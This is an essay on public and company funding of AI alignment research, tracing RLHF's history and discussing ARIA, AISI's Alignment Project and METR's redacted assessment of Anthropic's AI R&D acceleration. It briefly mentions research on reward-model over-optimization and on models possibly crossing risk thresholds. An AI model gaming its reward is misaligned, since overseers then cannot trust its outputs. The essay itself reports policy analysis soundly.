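In July 2026 the US government pledged $5 billion for AI in federally backed science, though it expected its total research spending to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The pledge is for using AI to do science, not for making AI do what people want.

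Company spending on alignment is much harder to establish. The work behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was originally going to include a check of how Anthropic divided its computing between safety and improving its models' capabilities. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Company and donor contributions to public programmes are easier to find, but they show little about what companies spend on their own staff and machines.

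### Useful research as a by-product

Supporters of basic research often point to AI when they ask for money. AIMBE's leaflet credits NSF with building the foundation for ChatGPT, Alexa and Siri. Supporters usually conclude from such examples that funders should back a wide range of research without asking what it will be good for, because nobody could have predicted which parts would matter.

The history of RLHF supports the claim that it is hard to predict what funded research will produce. NSF made the award that supported TAMER years before TAMER existed, and the most influential result of the EU's spending on robot swarms was a method for learning from comparisons.

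The history gives less support to basic research as a category, because DARPA, the Navy and the Army paid for several of the components and all had practical aims. Those aims differed, and none of these funders was trying to build a chatbot. Their record supports having many funders with different aims more than it supports any one kind of grant.

This history also complicates AIMBE's claim about NSF. The papers that the 2017 team named as its models received European, French and Navy funding. NSF did support TAMER, which learned from numerical rewards, but the stronger case for NSF is that it helped build reinforcement learning as a field.

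The main objection to the argument is that it is based only on grants that worked. Nobody knows what share of robot-learning grants contributed to RLHF. The share may not be low, and the other grants may have been useful in other ways, but a government cannot determine from one success how much broad research to fund.

Each success may also have mattered less than it seems, since companies would probably have developed RLHF before long without the robotics papers on preferences. Losing all publicly funded reinforcement learning research and the people it trained would have made a much larger difference. The history therefore gives governments more reason to sustain a field and its students than to expect a particular discovery. That makes a fall in the number of grants worrying even if the most promising projects still get funded, because reviewers in 2002 or 2008 would not have known which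 projects were the most promising.

### Paying for alignment directly

People who expect very capable AI soon doubt there is time to wait for by-products. Eleven years passed between Akrour's first paper on preferences and InstructGPT. METR estimates that Anthropic is now improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. If that continues, a result in 2037 may come too late to influence the systems that matter most.

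The 2017 experiment is the best historical evidence for funding alignment directly. Christiano pursued it to align AI, not to train robots better, and it led to a practical method within five years.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is a less encouraging example. It too began as alignment research, with some funding for that purpose, but very little of it became part of standard language model training. Two cases are far too few to estimate a success rate, and both are well known, so they have the same selection problem as the by-products.

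Work without an alignment label can also reach companies' models quickly. Direct preference optimization reached a major company's models within about a year. Its inventors started from a method companies already used, whereas Akrour's group had no language model to apply its idea to. How soon companies adopt a project's results may therefore depend more on how close the project is to current systems than on whether its funder calls it alignment.

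Sceptics of direct funding reply that funders are bad at choosing among unproven ideas. ARIA's experience shows how this can happen. The original plan for Safeguarded AI included paying a dedicated team to develop the specialized AI that the programme would need. In late 2025, shortly before applications closed, the director, David Dalrymple, told colleagues that the agency would probably choose nobody. Dalrymple now expected ordinary commercial models to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) recounts that the chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and the chief executive agreed.

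The agency moved the £18 million it had set aside for this work to its mathematical tools. Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the plan was also weak because it relied on countries agreeing to put powerful AI behind mathematical safeguards, and a timely agreement had come to look less likely.

The plan ARIA's experts made in early 2024 was out of date in less than two years, but they noticed and stopped before committing the money. Teams that had prepared applications presumably lost their work, which is a smaller loss than several years of unnecessary research. In its annual report, ARIA describes such changes as "bold revisions" made to keep up with the technology.

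Symbrion allowed a different kind of flexibility. The grant continued to pay its researchers when they moved from swarms to general methods for learning from preferences. A director can redirect a whole programme when the field changes, but researchers with this freedom can follow an idea that no director has noticed. The early history of RLHF contains more examples of researchers doing this, though a history assembled from successful papers would tend to include them.

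Expert reviewers might not have done much better than directors. If Christiano remembers correctly, many people qualified to judge a 2015 proposal on training AI with human feedback would have called it impractical. Basic research faces the same problem, since NSF also relies on expert review.

The Alignment Project offers a way to find out how well funders choose. AISI shortlisted 101 proposals and announced 60 grants, leaving about 41 that reviewers thought promising but AISI did not fund. Following both groups for several years could show whether the funded researchers produced better work, after adjusting for their additional money. A stronger test would choose by lottery among proposals that reviewers rated about equally. NSF's 2027 request includes a unit for metascience, or research on how science works, which could study this kind of question.

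### Leaving methods to companies

Companies have the models, computing power and paid labellers, so perhaps governments should let them develop alignment methods themselves. The history of RLHF after 2017 supports this. Training models to summarize took OpenAI thousands of hours of labelling, and Constitutional AI depended on models that no university group had at the time.

Direct preference optimization counts against the argument, because a university group invented it when companies were already investing heavily in the same problem. The group used public comparisons that OpenAI and Anthropic had collected. That suggests even companies with capable researchers can get more out of their data by letting outsiders use it.

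A more general objection is that companies will spend too little on safety work that doesn't improve their products. RLHF is a poor test of this, since it made language models both safer and easier to sell. A company has less reason to pay for research whose main benefit is to prevent a rare accident, especially if the benefit would go to the public and competitors while the company bore the whole cost.

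Some company research does not fit the objection well. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published a careful study of how optimizing against a reward model goes wrong, which any competitor could use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are partners in a fund that gives grants to outside researchers. But over-optimized models also write badly, so Gao's study had commercial value, and a donation of £5.6 million to the fund may bring goodwill as well as knowledge. Without accounts of how companies divide their money and computing, the claim that they underfund safety is based more on their incentives than on any measurement.

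The history gives another reason for caution, because these methods developed through published research. Academics published the earlier methods, which the 2017 team read and cited. OpenAI and DeepMind then published the 2017 method, and universities could improve it. If companies did most alignment research and kept it private, outsiders could neither check it nor build on it. Companies now have stronger reasons for secrecy than they had in 2017. Anthropic described its redactions to METR's assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Someone worried about dangerous AI might share that concern, but withholding such information could also keep useful safety methods from a competitor whose systems need them.

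### What outsiders do best

A more modest proposal is for public funders to pay for work that companies cannot do credibly or have little reason to do. Its supporters usually give independent evaluation and research on how people judge AI as examples.

Research on human judgement fits the proposal well. Thomaz, in studying how people use rewards, and Knox, in testing the standard model of preference, each questioned an assumption that engineers had built into their algorithms, and neither needed a large model. The UK government, describing its fund in *The Alignment Project*, also says that progress will need contributions from the cognitive sciences.

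American spending does not reflect this. Of the $636 million that NSF spent on AI in 2024, about $12 million, or 2%, went through its directorate for social, behavioural and economic sciences. The computing directorate also funds some research on people, so the total share for such research is higher. But the social science directorate had the deepest cut of those Widder lists.

Evaluation is also a good fit for public funding because a company that assesses its own systems has an interest in the result. METR (2026) published a review in May of a risk report that Anthropic had issued in February, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One weakness was a survey of how people used the model. METR objected to its sample size, the lack of detail in its questions, and the way they were framed, all faults that a researcher on human judgement would look for.

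Independent evaluation can also help funders choose what to fund. ARIA redirected £18 million when it cancelled part of its programme. Dalrymple said one reason for the cancellation was that measurements of the latest models by METR, an outside evaluator, had exceeded expectations.

The early history does not support limiting outsiders to this kind of work, because universities also contributed methods. A funder that followed the proposal strictly would have turned down Akrour's group in 2011 and the inventors of direct preference optimization in 2023. The proposal makes more sense as a guide to what else to fund than as a reason to stop funding methods. Outsiders who do evaluation also need a company's permission to see much of the evidence, a practical difficulty that the robotics researchers did not face.

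### From Tetris to confidential data

Knox and Stone's 2008 TAMER experiment needed only a Tetris program and nine people, so another group could have repeated it in a few weeks without asking anyone for access. Much of the important evidence about AI now concerns unreleased models, internal experiments and the way companies use AI in their own research. This need for access is the biggest change in the conditions for outside research since TAMER, and funding alone can solve only part of the problem.

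Computing is the easiest part to fix with money. According to the AAU, NSF gives researchers shared computing through a pilot programme, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, and supports 29 AI institutes. If AISI divided Amazon's £5 million of credits equally among 60 projects, each would get about £83,000. That could pay for many experiments on small models, but not for training a leading one.

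Researchers depend more on companies' goodwill for data. A company can release a dataset that thousands of people use for years, as happened with the preference comparisons used in direct preference optimization. But a researcher who needs new kinds of comparisons from a new model has to persuade a company to provide them or raise the money to collect them.

Only the company can provide its internal records, and METR's work at Anthropic shows the difference they make. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined the company's data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. Any large public funder could afford that much labour, roughly half a year's work for one person, but the access was much harder to get.

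Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that once the scores of unreleased models are included, the data no longer fit a single jump in progress followed by a return to the old rate. Someone who looked only at released models could still argue for that reading. METR's central estimate was that scores on Anthropic's own capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included other developers' models.

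Readers cannot resolve this uncertainty because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions included estimates of how quickly Anthropic's algorithms were improving and details of what might slow progress. METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right, and it published a table of the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. METR's staff also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems and unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

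Knox and Stone's readers could judge TAMER by comparing its 66 lines with the scores of other programs, whereas METR's readers have to trust METR. Its record gives them some reason to do so. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the assessment, METR agreed that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Someone who read only the public version of the risk report would have had much less information to judge by.

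METR would still depend on companies if it had public funding. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models, mostly to analyse data. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. A government grant might pay for more staff and for models at full price, but Anthropic would still decide what METR could see and publish.

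Governments have other ways to get access. Mowshowitz endorses a suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full assessment and whatever else it knows. Legislators would have the evidence, but they would need experts to interpret it and might have good reasons not to publish it. A fund with company partners could ask them for models and records as well as cash. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft already support the Alignment Project. A researcher studying why a model misbehaves might gain more from a few weeks' access to its training data than from another £100,000.
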